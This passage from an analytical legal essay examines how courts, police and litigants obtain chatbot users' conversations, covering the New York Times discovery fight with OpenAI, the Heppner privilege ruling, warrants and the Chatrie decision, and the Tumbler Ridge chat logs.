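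Stein's argument about voluntary disclosure was a response to *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), OpenAI's best precedent. In that case, an appeals court stopped financial regulators from obtaining thousands of wiretapped phone calls before a judge had separated out the irrelevant ones, and held that a protective order was not enough. Stein distinguished the case because the calls had been recorded secretly, and possibly illegally, while ChatGPT users had given their words to OpenAI, which lawfully kept them.

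This is a real difference, but it doesn't fully answer the court's objection in *Rajaratnam*. That objection did not depend entirely on how the recordings were made, because the appeals court wrote that the regulator had no right to irrelevant conversations "even if lawfully intercepted". Users had also volunteered their chats to OpenAI, not to newspapers' lawyers. Some people described in the chats had volunteered nothing; Dana's brother Owen, for example, did not tell OpenAI about his epilepsy.

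Voluntary disclosure would be a weak reason for email too, since people voluntarily give their messages to Google. OpenAI argued that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages. One reason a court would not is the Stored Communications Act, which generally prevents email providers from disclosing the contents of messages in civil lawsuits but may not cover chatbots. OpenAI's objection of 24 November relies on the general discovery rules and a general right to privacy, and does not cite the act.

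### What Stein wrote about ownership

Stein's order also raised the question of who owns the logs. The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that Stein called OpenAI's legal ownership of the logs uncontested. This seems to contradict the ownership clause in OpenAI's terms of use, which favours the user.

The National Law Review instead describes the passage as being about whether OpenAI had lawfully retained the logs. That reading fits Stein's argument better. He was comparing the chats with wiretaps that might have been illegal, so it mattered whether OpenAI had obtained and kept its records lawfully, and he did not need to decide who owned the words in them.

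Even on the first reading, "uncontested" means only that nobody in the case disputed OpenAI's ownership. OpenAI had little reason to dispute it, and the users were not there to do so. The remark shouldn't count as a ruling that users have lost the rights the contract gives them.

Users' ownership rights would not have kept their chats out of the lawsuit. Under the federal rules, a party must produce relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control", even if somebody else owns them. An accountant, for example, may have to hand over a client's papers. OpenAI relied on this rule when it told the publishers that it did not have possession, custody or control of its Enterprise customers' logs. Its business and consumer contracts have nearly identical ownership clauses, but only consumers' chats went into the sample.

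### The order for 88 million more

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating copyrighted books and articles. They are useful to the publishers because later chats would show only the copied text that got past the filter. The order was short, and Wang promised to explain her reasoning in a later opinion.

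According to a motion of 9 July 2026 (News Plaintiffs, 2026), OpenAI had assembled these logs in two sets, one of 78 million conversations and another of 10 million, for Giraffe, an internal project on regurgitation. It had collected and de-identified the larger set by June 2023. That set might still contain chats that users later deleted, because deleting a chat doesn't remove de-identified copies.

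OpenAI resisted producing these sets, arguing that they were incomplete and unrepresentative and citing user privacy. In May 2026, it told the publishers that the set of 78 million had been available to them since April 2025, on a computer it had set up for inspecting training data. The publishers replied that OpenAI had either disclosed the set without realising it or hidden it among other files.

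Neither explanation is reassuring for users. In November 2025 OpenAI warned that producing 20 million chats would be among the largest transfers of private information a federal district court had ever ordered. If its later account is correct, the other side's experts already had access to nearly four times as many chats.

### The sanctions motion

In their July motion, the publishers ask the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the logs. They allege that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of consumer chats at least 24 times, which made them unsearchable, and destroyed nearly all of its API logs. They also allege that it destroyed billions of consumer chats that users had deleted or chosen not to save, and that deletions continued after the order of 13 May 2025.

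These allegations differ in seriousness. Compressing a log does not destroy it, and OpenAI later decompressed millions of logs for the sample. Users had requested many of the deletions before May 2025, and Wang had refused in January to order OpenAI to keep everything. This only partly helps OpenAI, because a company facing a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence even without a specific order.

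Deletions after 13 May are harder to defend. The publishers say that while the order was in force, OpenAI lost more than a million of the conversations they had selected, or 5% of the sample, and substituted others. It replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. The motion puts the total at 10% of the sample, although these figures add up to just under 9%. At a hearing in February 2026, Wang said there was an "ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied.

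In the motion, the publishers also accuse OpenAI of misleading the court about its ability to search chats. In May 2025 an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco, said in a declaration that the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content. The publishers allege that OpenAI had already built search tools for Project Giraffe and had searched API logs for the Times's examples soon after the newspaper sued. The public version of the motion blacks out much of Monaco's later testimony, so outsiders can't check how far it contradicts the declaration.

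If the allegation is true, OpenAI might have been able to find many of the relevant chats early, without handing over 20 million chats. The publishers argue that the long sampling process "may not have been necessary". But they rejected a search when OpenAI offered one in October 2025, so they share some responsibility for the exposure of unrelated chats.

The publishers' complaint about redaction puts their interests in direct conflict with those of users. OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025 after using an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions. Wang counted 15.4 million logs, an average of over 1,200 redactions each. According to the motion, she called this "mind boggling" at a hearing on 15 January 2026 and described the data as "unusable". A week later OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions. The publishers say it still hides many of their names and web addresses,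 which makes the logs harder to search.

When Stein cited de-identification as a safeguard on 5 January, OpenAI had delivered only the heavily redacted version. It delivered the more lightly redacted version after his ruling, so users may have had less protection than the sample offered when he approved its production. OpenAI may have removed far more than privacy required, perhaps to make the logs less useful to its opponents. But a filter that leaves enough text to study how people use ChatGPT will also leave many of their personal stories.

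The publishers want the court to find that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying of their work, to tell the jury so, and to bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise. They also want their costs reimbursed and a ban on OpenAI using the sample of 20 million chats for any purpose, while they could still use it to show how ChatGPT works. If the court agreed, OpenAI could not use the sample in its fair use defence, although that defence was one of the main reasons for giving the publishers unrelated chats.

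OpenAI responded in August, accusing the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on discovery. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the disputed conduct as routine in a hard-fought case.

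The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion. The larger question of fair use was also undecided when *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on the case on 2 November.

### Users without a seat in court

Two ChatGPT users tried to join the case in 2025 to oppose the preservation order, and Wang denied both requests. Belanger (2025) reports in *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users* that the first user had filed on behalf of his company, which could file only through a lawyer. Wang also rejected the claim that her order amounted to mass surveillance.

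A court can't hear millions of people separately, and their absence is normal in disputes over business records. In *Matter of New York Times Co.* (1987), a federal appeals court recognised that the people disclosure may harm are usually not in court, so protecting them "rests heavily upon the shoulders of the trial judge". Wang considered users' privacy and called their interest in it sincere. But she had to rely on the two sides to describe that interest, and neither was a neutral representative.

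OpenAI argued for users' privacy, but it also stood to lose the lawsuit if the chats contained damaging evidence. The publishers called its concern for users a pretext. OpenAI's arguments could be right even if its motive was selfish, but the judges' distrust of the company may have hurt users who had done nothing to earn it. OpenAI also had little reason to raise questions that would have helped users but hurt its own case, such as why it had kept so many chats. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* said the dispute might never have arisen if OpenAI had collected less data and kept it for less time. But that would have been worse for people who, like Bucher, want their history to last.

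The court could have appointed an independent lawyer to argue for the users, with access to enough of the sample to test the de-identification. It could also have required OpenAI to notify the people affected. OpenAI posted general updates about the case on its website, but users could not tell from them whether their own chats were in the sample. The company received the list of selected conversations in August 2025, before it removed the details linking them to users, so it could presumably have told the account holders then and given them a chance to object.

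## A user's own chats as evidence: the Heppner case

Unlike the people whose chats went to the publishers' lawyers, Bradley Heppner was accused of a crime. In October 2025 a federal grand jury in New York charged him with fraud over his conduct as an executive of several companies. Prosecutors said he had cheated investors in one of them, GWG Holdings, of more than $150 million. Before the indictment, he had used Claude to work on his defence.

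According to his lawyers, he did this after receiving a grand jury subpoena and learning that he was the target of the investigation. He used Claude to prepare reports on defence strategy, including what he might argue about the facts and the law. Some of the information he typed in came from his lawyers, and he later shared the results with them, but they had not asked him to use Claude.

The government got the chats without Anthropic's help. When FBI agents arrested Heppner in November, they searched his home with a warrant and seized papers and devices that held about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. His lawyers claimed that these were privileged, meaning that a legal rule kept them out of evidence, and prosecutors agreed not to read them until a judge decided. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled for the government on 10 February 2026 and published his reasons a week later (Rakoff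 (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*). He knew of no earlier American case on the question. Heppner was convicted at trial in May of securities fraud, wire fraud and other charges.

### Why Rakoff refused attorney-client privilege

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff found that Heppner's chats lacked at least two of these elements, and perhaps all three.

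Rakoff thought the claim failed simply because Claude is not a lawyer. Some commentators had argued that using a chatbot is more like using a word processor than talking to someone. He replied that writing in a word processor doesn't make a document privileged either. He added, quoting law professor Ira Robbins's essay *Against an AI Privilege*, that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and can be disciplined.

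Rakoff also found that the chats were not confidential, mainly because of Anthropic's privacy policy. In the February 2025 version, Anthropic told users that it collected their prompts and Claude's replies, used such data for training, and might disclose it to third parties, including government regulators. Anthropic could also disclose personal data in connection with a dispute or lawsuit, even without a subpoena. Rakoff cited Judge Stein's remark in the New York Times case that users had voluntarily disclosed their conversations to OpenAI.

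This part of the opinion is open to criticism. In February 2025 Anthropic did not yet train on ordinary users' chats by default, so the policy's mention of training is weak evidence of what happened to Heppner's. Email companies also reserve the right to give messages to the authorities, but clients don't normally lose their privilege by writing to a lawyer through Gmail. Rakoff made a better comparison with telling an outsider. A client who repeats a lawyer's advice to a friend can lose the privilege, and Rakoff held that Heppner likewise lost it for anything his lawyers had told him that he then typed into Claude.

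Rakoff called the purpose of the chats a closer question. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude for the "express purpose of talking to counsel". But because they had not told him to use it, Rakoff asked whether he had wanted legal advice from Claude itself. Claude disclaims giving legal advice, as prosecutors had confirmed by asking it. If the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent, as some outside experts do. The chats did not become privileged when he later gave them to his lawyers.

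The National Law Review argues that the ruling depended on Anthropic's consumer privacy terms and the lack of direction from a lawyer, and that changing either would change the analysis. A business account with stricter terms would help with confidentiality, but Claude still wouldn't be a lawyer. Direction from a lawyer would probably help more.

### Work product and the Warner ruling

Work-product protection is a separate rule that covers material prepared for litigation, including notes that nobody sends to a lawyer. Rakoff held that it protects lawyers' thinking and so covers only material prepared by lawyers or at their request. Heppner had acted on his own, and his lawyers conceded that the documents did not reflect their strategy, though they had affected it. Rakoff declined to follow *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), in which a magistrate judge in the same district had protected a litigant's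 messages without requiring a lawyer to direct the work. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls this part of his decision surprising.

On the day Rakoff announced his ruling, Anthony Patti, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, reached the opposite conclusion in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* (2026). Sohyon Warner was representing herself in an employment dispute, and the companies she was suing wanted all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Patti found the request late, irrelevant and barred by work-product protection. He held that Warner had not waived that protection by using ChatGPT, because a waiver requires disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one. He described chatbots as "tools, not persons" and wrote that the defendants' preoccupation with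 her use of AI "needs to abate".

The outcomes of the two cases are easier to reconcile than their reasoning. Warner was acting as her own lawyer, so protecting her notes fits even Rakoff's view of the rule. The federal rule for civil cases also expressly covers documents prepared by a party, and Heppner was a criminal defendant. But *Shih* was a civil case and Rakoff still rejected it, which suggests he would refuse protection to a civil litigant who has a lawyer but consults a chatbot on their own.

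The judges also disagree about whether typing something into a chatbot counts as disclosing it to someone. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends Rakoff's approach. But the test for waiving work-product protection is whether an opponent is likely to see the notes, and the fact that a chatbot, unlike a word processor, replies to the user has little bearing on that.

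Rakoff held that Heppner's documents had never qualified for work-product protection, and he discussed waiver only in connection with attorney-client privilege. Some accounts make the conflict look sharper than it is. For example, Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs in on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) incorrectly reports that Heppner lost work-product protection by sharing his material with AI.

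Later civil rulings have mostly favoured users. Several courts have expressly declined to follow Heppner, according to Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable*. On 3 June 2026 a Texas business court protected a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations about a lawsuit. The next day a New York state judge, Rhonda Fischer, blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for the ChatGPT records of John Recchio, who was representing himself in a business dispute. She distinguished Heppner because it was a criminal case, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). Recchio's opponents said they would appeal. None of these decisions binds courts across the country, so a litigant's protection still depends on the judge.

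The protection also has limits. After reading the withheld chats privately, the Texas judge ordered the plaintiff to hand over some pages that were not work product, and to disclose which of the other side's documents it had given to ChatGPT. Chats that have nothing to do with a lawsuit get no protection. If Dana Whitlock crashed her school bus and injured passengers sued her, even a judge who agreed with Patti would probably let them see her question about blackouts, because she asked it out of worry about her health and her licence, not to prepare a defence.

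### Chats found on phones and computers

*They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026), a Washington Post review of public records and local news, found 12 court cases in the past two years that cited chatbot logs. The real number is probably higher, because police and litigants don't have to present everything they collect. A few of the cases began when a provider reported a user to the police, but police often read chats on a suspect's phone with the suspect's permission. Americans can generally refuse a phone search unless the police have a warrant. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers said of people who consent, "They shouldn't, but they do."

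One of them was a student at Missouri State University. In August 2025 somebody damaged 17 cars in a campus car park. Police suspected the student, and the following month they woke him and he agreed to let them search his phone. They found that at about 3:47 a.m. on the night of the damage he had asked ChatGPT how much trouble he would be in if he had smashed several cars. He later added, "Is there any way they could know it was me". Police arrested him several days after the search, based on those messages. He pleaded guilty to felony property damage and received five years' probation.

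In a civil case, the other side can demand chats from the user during discovery. A Michigan tyre salesman's former employer sued him, alleging that he had solicited its customers after joining a rival. He denied electronically signing a noncompete agreement. After months of discovery, his lawyer volunteered a complete search of his devices to show that he had nothing to hide. The search turned up a chat from after the lawsuit began, in which he asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted a year earlier and whether a subpoena would make a difference. The employer argued that the chat undermined his denial and showed that he had tampered with evidence. In August 2026 the judge found "compelling evidence" that he had intentionally withheld information and ordered him to pay some of the employer's legal fees.

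The salesman might have tried to claim work-product protection, since he was asking about an ongoing lawsuit. But his lawyer had already given the devices to his opponent, and that kind of disclosure waives the protection even under Patti's test.

Users who bring a lawsuit can also have their chats made public. A teenager known in court as R.K.C. sued four social media companies, blaming them for his addiction and mental health problems. The companies' lawyers put his private ChatGPT conversations into the public record, including one in which he asked what his father had meant by a remark about the settlement. His lawyers said the logs did not affect the outcome of the case.

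### Demands to the provider

If police can't get the chats from a device, they can ask the provider. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires American authorities to produce at least a subpoena for account details such as a name or payment record, and a warrant for prompts and replies. A subpoena often needs no judge's approval, whereas a judge issues a warrant only on probable cause. Foreign police generally have to go through Irish legal process to get data on users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. OpenAI tells users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids telling them or the circumstances are exceptional, such as when someone is in danger. Anthropic also requires valid legal process except in emergencies, and may reject overly broad requests.

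Police can also ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek a warrant. If the user deletes a chat during that time, OpenAI keeps a copy. Christakis warns that such requests "quietly defeat" the delete button and temporary chats.

The warrant requirement may be law as well as company policy. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, because for more than 20 years courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website as electronic communications. On that view, police need a warrant for the replies as well as the prompts. The federal government seems to act on the same assumption. Homeland Security cited the act in a warrant to OpenAI, and the FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI. Pfefferkorn concedes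 that the Homeland Security agent may have copied the wording from an older form.

In a private lawsuit, OpenAI may object to a party's demand for an opponent's chats if the party has not first exhausted its efforts to get them from the opponent, according to the company's April 2026 guidance on civil subpoenas.

The table shows how many government requests OpenAI and Anthropic received. The newest figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. As of July, the latest government-request report listed on Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) covered the second half of 2025.

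| Provider and period | Requests for account data | Requests for chat content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI received 75 government requests for user content in the second half of 2025, nearly twice as many as in the previous six months and eleven times as many as in late 2024. It granted 62 of them and disclosed the content of 84 accounts, up from 17 in late 2024, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. It granted only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic provided data for both content requests it received, which covered eight accounts.

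These numbers are tiny for services with hundreds of millions of users. But they exclude chats that police read on someone's phone, as happened in Missouri, and OpenAI can report American national security requests only as a range, here 0 to 249.

### Reverse-prompt warrants and the Chatrie ruling

A reverse-prompt warrant would require a provider to identify everyone who typed particular words, whereas an ordinary warrant names a suspect or an account. Police already use similar warrants to find people who searched Google for a particular phrase. The EFF warns that these warrants could cover everyone who looked up a well-known politician or a busy street.

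The nearest known example for a chatbot is the Homeland Security warrant to OpenAI, which Forbes revealed in October 2025. An undercover agent was chatting with the administrator of several dark web sites that hosted child abuse images. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies. According to heise online's *Precedent*, one prompt asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and another led to a poem in the style of Donald Trump about the song "Y.M.C.A." The government asked OpenAI to identify who had typed the prompts and to provide that person's other conversations and payment data. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public.

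Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considers this warrant properly limited because it targeted one person already linked to a crime, and the long, distinctive replies made a mistaken match unlikely. The same technique could identify many innocent people to police if the prompt were common. If police investigating a hit-and-run requested the names of everyone in the state who had asked ChatGPT about blackouts and driving, they would get the names of Dana, worried relatives and nursing students.

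The constitutional question is whether such a demand is a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, because a search normally requires a warrant. Under the third-party doctrine, people have no protected privacy in information they voluntarily give to a business. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in the 1970s for bank records and dialled phone numbers. Read literally, it would cover every prompt users send to a chatbot company. In 2018, however, the Court refused to apply it to phone companies' records of their customers' past locations.

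The U.S. Supreme Court extended that exception on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery had used a "geofence" warrant to make Google identify phones that had been near a credit union. Six of the nine justices agreed that obtaining Okello Chatrie's location history was a search, even though it covered only about two hours and he had turned the feature on. The majority compared such records to emails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when Google stores them. It also held that people don't give up their privacy from the government just by using ordinary phone services.

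Chats look much more like emails and documents than like bank records, so under *Chatrie* police probably need a warrant to read them. The government could argue that chatbot users deliberately send their words to a company, whereas a phone records its location automatically. Before the ruling, Pfefferkorn predicted that courts would disagree about how far it applied to AI, since many courts had read the 2018 decision narrowly.

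*Chatrie* does not settle whether a reverse-prompt warrant can be lawful. A valid warrant must rest on probable cause and describe specifically what police may search, which is difficult when they don't know whom they are looking for. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the geofence warrant met those requirements. State courts already disagree about whether police need a warrant for a reverse keyword search. Colorado's highest court required one in 2023, while Pennsylvania's held in 2025 that police did not need one, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) argues that *Chatrie* casts serious doubt on applying the third-party doctrine to digital information, which would weaken the Pennsylvania ruling.

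Providers may be able to prevent broad searches of user data themselves. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In 2025 it moved location histories onto users' own devices, and says it can no longer answer such warrants. OpenAI's policy requires police to identify an account "unambiguously", which would rule out a search for everyone who typed a common prompt. But the company could change its policy, and a judge might not accept the policy as a reason to refuse a search.

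*Chatrie* would not have helped Heppner, because the FBI had a warrant and he did not challenge it. The Fourth Amendment controls how the government gets evidence, whereas privilege can keep evidence out of court even if the government got it lawfully.

### The proposal for an AI privilege

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants chats to have that kind of protection. He argued in 2025 that society protects what people tell doctors and lawyers because it benefits when people can speak freely to them, and that "the same level of protection needs to apply to conversations with AI". The best argument for this is that some people confide in chatbots because they can't afford therapy. Under present law they don't get a privilege, but someone who pays to tell a therapist the same things for the same reason does.

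The analogy with doctors is weaker than it sounds, because federal courts recognise a privilege for psychotherapists but no general one for doctors, although most states have one. Robbins's point about professional duty is the larger difficulty. A lawyer who misuses a client's secrets can lose the right to practise, but OpenAI has no comparable duty. Altman is asking courts to treat these conversations as more confidential than his own company does, since by default it trains on personal users' chats and uses them to choose advertisements on some plans.

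Courts would also lose evidence like the Missouri student's messages, which helped to solve a crime, and the salesman's, which helped to show that he had withheld information from the court. A privilege could protect OpenAI too, because the company could invoke other users' privilege to avoid producing chats like those The New York Times obtained. A user who sued OpenAI could still waive their own privilege, since clients usually control it. Judges would have to decide which of a user's conversations resembled a consultation.

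Laura Abelson, a law professor who specialises in evidence, told The Washington Post that courts are very unlikely to create such a privilege while the field is unregulated. Legislators could create a narrower privilege for health or legal services whose providers accept a professional's duties, including a ban on using the conversations for training or advertising. This would address much of Robbins's objection and give people who can't afford a therapist or lawyer some of the protection that Altman describes. The narrower privilege would not have covered Heppner's chats unless Anthropic had accepted those duties.

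## Chats of the dead: the Tumbler Ridge records

Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old from British Columbia, died before anyone asked to read her chats, so she could not object in court as Heppner could. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, and finally herself.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed them and some recommended contacting Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to The Next Web (2026). She opened a second account, which OpenAI detected only after the police released her name.

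Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco in April 2026. Thirty people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, followed in September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia's government and the school district sued too. By November there were 41 lawsuits, and OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss them all (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The company argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, as it protects books and video games, and that it had no duty to warn the police.

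### Judge Corley's order on the chat logs

OpenAI also wanted the court to seal thousands of messages between Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

Evidence that the two sides exchange before trial can stay private under a protective order, as the 20 million chats in the New York Times case did. But once a party files evidence with the court, American judges presume the public may read it. In California's federal courts, anyone seeking to seal a document that bears on the merits of a case must give compelling reasons, supported by specific facts, that outweigh this presumption. The appeals court that set out the test in *Kamakana v. Honolulu* (2006) held that embarrassment or the risk of more lawsuits is not enough.

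Corley found that OpenAI had not met this burden. She called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" because the media had already made many of the conversations public. *Mother Jones* had described some of them in September and November. Press coverage is a good reason to refuse to seal those passages, but a weaker reason to release messages that no journalist has seen. A blanket request treats both kinds alike, although the party asking for secrecy is supposed to separate them.

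She granted the plaintiffs' request for narrow redactions of "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives or other weapons, but rejected their request to redact "potential minor sexual content". The user had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems, and ChatGPT's replies to her are a central issue in the lawsuits. If the court redacted them, outsiders would have to rely on one side's account of how the chatbot behaved.

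OpenAI also cited British Columbia's privacy law and the continuing police investigation. Corley answered that neither the police nor the province had asked her to seal anything, and that the province opposed sealing. She dismissed the company's "vague reference" to privacy law, adding that in more than a month no person or body from British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest.

That last point is less convincing than the others. A classmate or doctor whom Van Rootselaar mentioned can't object to sentences they have never read, and two of the people she was most likely to write about, her mother and brother, are dead. As in the New York Times case, only a company with its own reasons for wanting secrecy represented the people in the chats in court.

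Corley set the release for 8 December. On 7 December, Faisal (2026) reported in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* that the plaintiffs would file new complaints the next day with long quotations from the chats. The two sides had until 10 December to discuss redactions to the complete logs and until 17 December to argue for sealing particular passages, so the public may get the chats in stages.

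### Does the Stored Communications Act cover ChatGPT?

OpenAI's remaining argument was that the Stored Communications Act required the court to keep the logs sealed. Corley found that the company, which had the burden of proof, had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. She did not rule that the act never covers chatbots, so another company could win with a fuller argument, and other judges need not follow her.

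The act protects messages held by two kinds of service. An "electronic communication service" lets people send and receive messages, as an email provider does. A "remote computing service" stores or processes data for the public. Pfefferkorn thinks chatbot companies are at least one of these and perhaps both. She cites the surveillance law experts Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who argue from the act's legislative history that a prompt counts as the contents of a communication even when no second person receives it.

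The best counterargument is that ChatGPT users send messages to OpenAI itself rather than using it to message other people. In *In re JetBlue* (2005), a federal judge held that an airline did not become a communication service just because passengers sent it their details through its website. Pfefferkorn may be right that prompts are electronic communications, but OpenAI would still have to be a kind of provider the law covers.

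"Remote computing service" seems a better description of a chatbot, but the act protects data held by such a service only if the provider may access it solely for storage and processing. OpenAI uses personal chats for training and advertising, so the act may not protect them. In 2024 a California appeals court relied on similar business uses when it held that the act did not stop Snap and Meta from giving a murder defendant the messages of the man he was accused of killing. The state's Supreme Court agreed to review that decision. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025) describes the business lobby's brief urging the court to apply the act even if companies can access messages for legitimate business purposes.

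If courts applied the appeals court's reasoning to chatbots, a company's ChatGPT account might have legal protection that its employees' personal accounts lack, because OpenAI does not train on business customers' chats. Someone who had switched training off would also have a better claim to that protection than someone who had left it on, though few users could guess that the setting might affect who can subpoena them.

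Losing the act's protection would matter most in private lawsuits. The act has no exception for civil subpoenas, so an email provider can refuse to give a spouse's messages to the other side in a divorce. If the act doesn't cover ChatGPT, OpenAI could object only on more general grounds, for instance that the request is too broad or that the other side should ask the user first. A judge could overrule those objections. Providers would also be freer to disclose chats voluntarily, subject to their own promises and state privacy laws. Users could no longer sue under the act, which sets minimum damages of $1,000. Police would probably still need a warrant under the Constitution after the *Chatrie* ruling.

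Corley's finding may therefore cost users more than it costs OpenAI.

### When OpenAI reports users to the police

Where the act applies, it lets a provider voluntarily give messages to American authorities if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency puts someone in danger of death or serious injury. The act doesn't require a report, so the company decides whether to make one. According to *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026), OpenAI's standard in 2025 was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and the company concluded that Van Rootselaar's account did not meet it.

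After the shooting, Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa. In a letter to him, OpenAI said it had made its criteria for reporting users to the police more flexible, because a user may never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack but still pose an imminent risk. The company said it would report the account it had banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today. Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

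Global News asked OpenAI exactly when it had changed the criteria, but OpenAI did not answer. The date matters because if OpenAI had loosened them before February, a second look at old bans might have led it to report Van Rootselaar in time. Solomon said the company would now recheck cases it had already flagged and report any that met the new standard to the Canadian police. OpenAI did not specifically confirm this to the news site BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

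The company treated suicide differently, at least in 2025. It did not tell the police about users who might harm themselves, "to respect people's privacy", according to Tuquero (2025). Parents who link their account to a teenager's can get an alert about possible danger, but OpenAI does not let them read the conversations.

OpenAI declined to tell Waldvogel and De Vynck how many users it has reported, but two cases are public. In May 2026, OpenAI contacted the FBI about a Florida man who had repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to rape and murder his former girlfriend. The police found that he had also been sending her anonymous texts. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. OpenAI also told the FBI about a man in Brazil who wanted to hire someone to kill him and his eight-year-old son, and the Brazilian police arrested him.

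Both reports may have saved lives, but we know about them because they led to arrests. If the police questioned a novelist about a fictional murder and then left, the public would probably never hear of it.

Such mistakes are hard to avoid when a company looks for a rare danger among a huge number of people. Altman said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. Suppose 800 of them were planning a serious attack, and an automated scan caught 99% of those but wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 other users. The scan would flag 792 dangerous people and about 800,000 harmless ones. If human reviewers then wrongly reported 1% of the harmless group to the police, that would be about 8,000 innocent people, ten times the number planning an attack. These rates are invented, and OpenAI's may be much better, but the company hasn't published its own.

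The families allege that OpenAI did not report Van Rootselaar because doing so would have exposed the volume of violent conversations on ChatGPT, according to Reuters' *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026). Annual figures for flags, reports, arrests and known mistakes would help to test this unproven claim, and would also show whether the looser criteria are sending police to the wrong people. Geist argues for this kind of transparency rather than more reporting to police. OpenAI told the Canadian government in February that it would work on transparency about its reports, but it was still withholding the number in August.

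Some plaintiffs want courts to impose a duty to report. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. According to McIntyre, OpenAI responded that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That argument may well succeed in court, but it is hard to reconcile with Altman's view that chats deserve the same confidentiality as conversations with doctors and lawyers.

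A narrower duty might apply only when a provider's reviewers have concluded that a user is dangerous, as the plaintiffs allege two OpenAI employees did. Such a duty would not require companies to monitor everyone, but it could tempt them to review fewer chats to avoid triggering it.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating and has ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting. The company has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI may have good legal grounds, but the challenge weakened its position before Corley because it was citing the province's privacy law to keep the chats secret in California while resisting an order from the province's privacy commissioner.

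### The Raine family and the Soelberg and Adams estates

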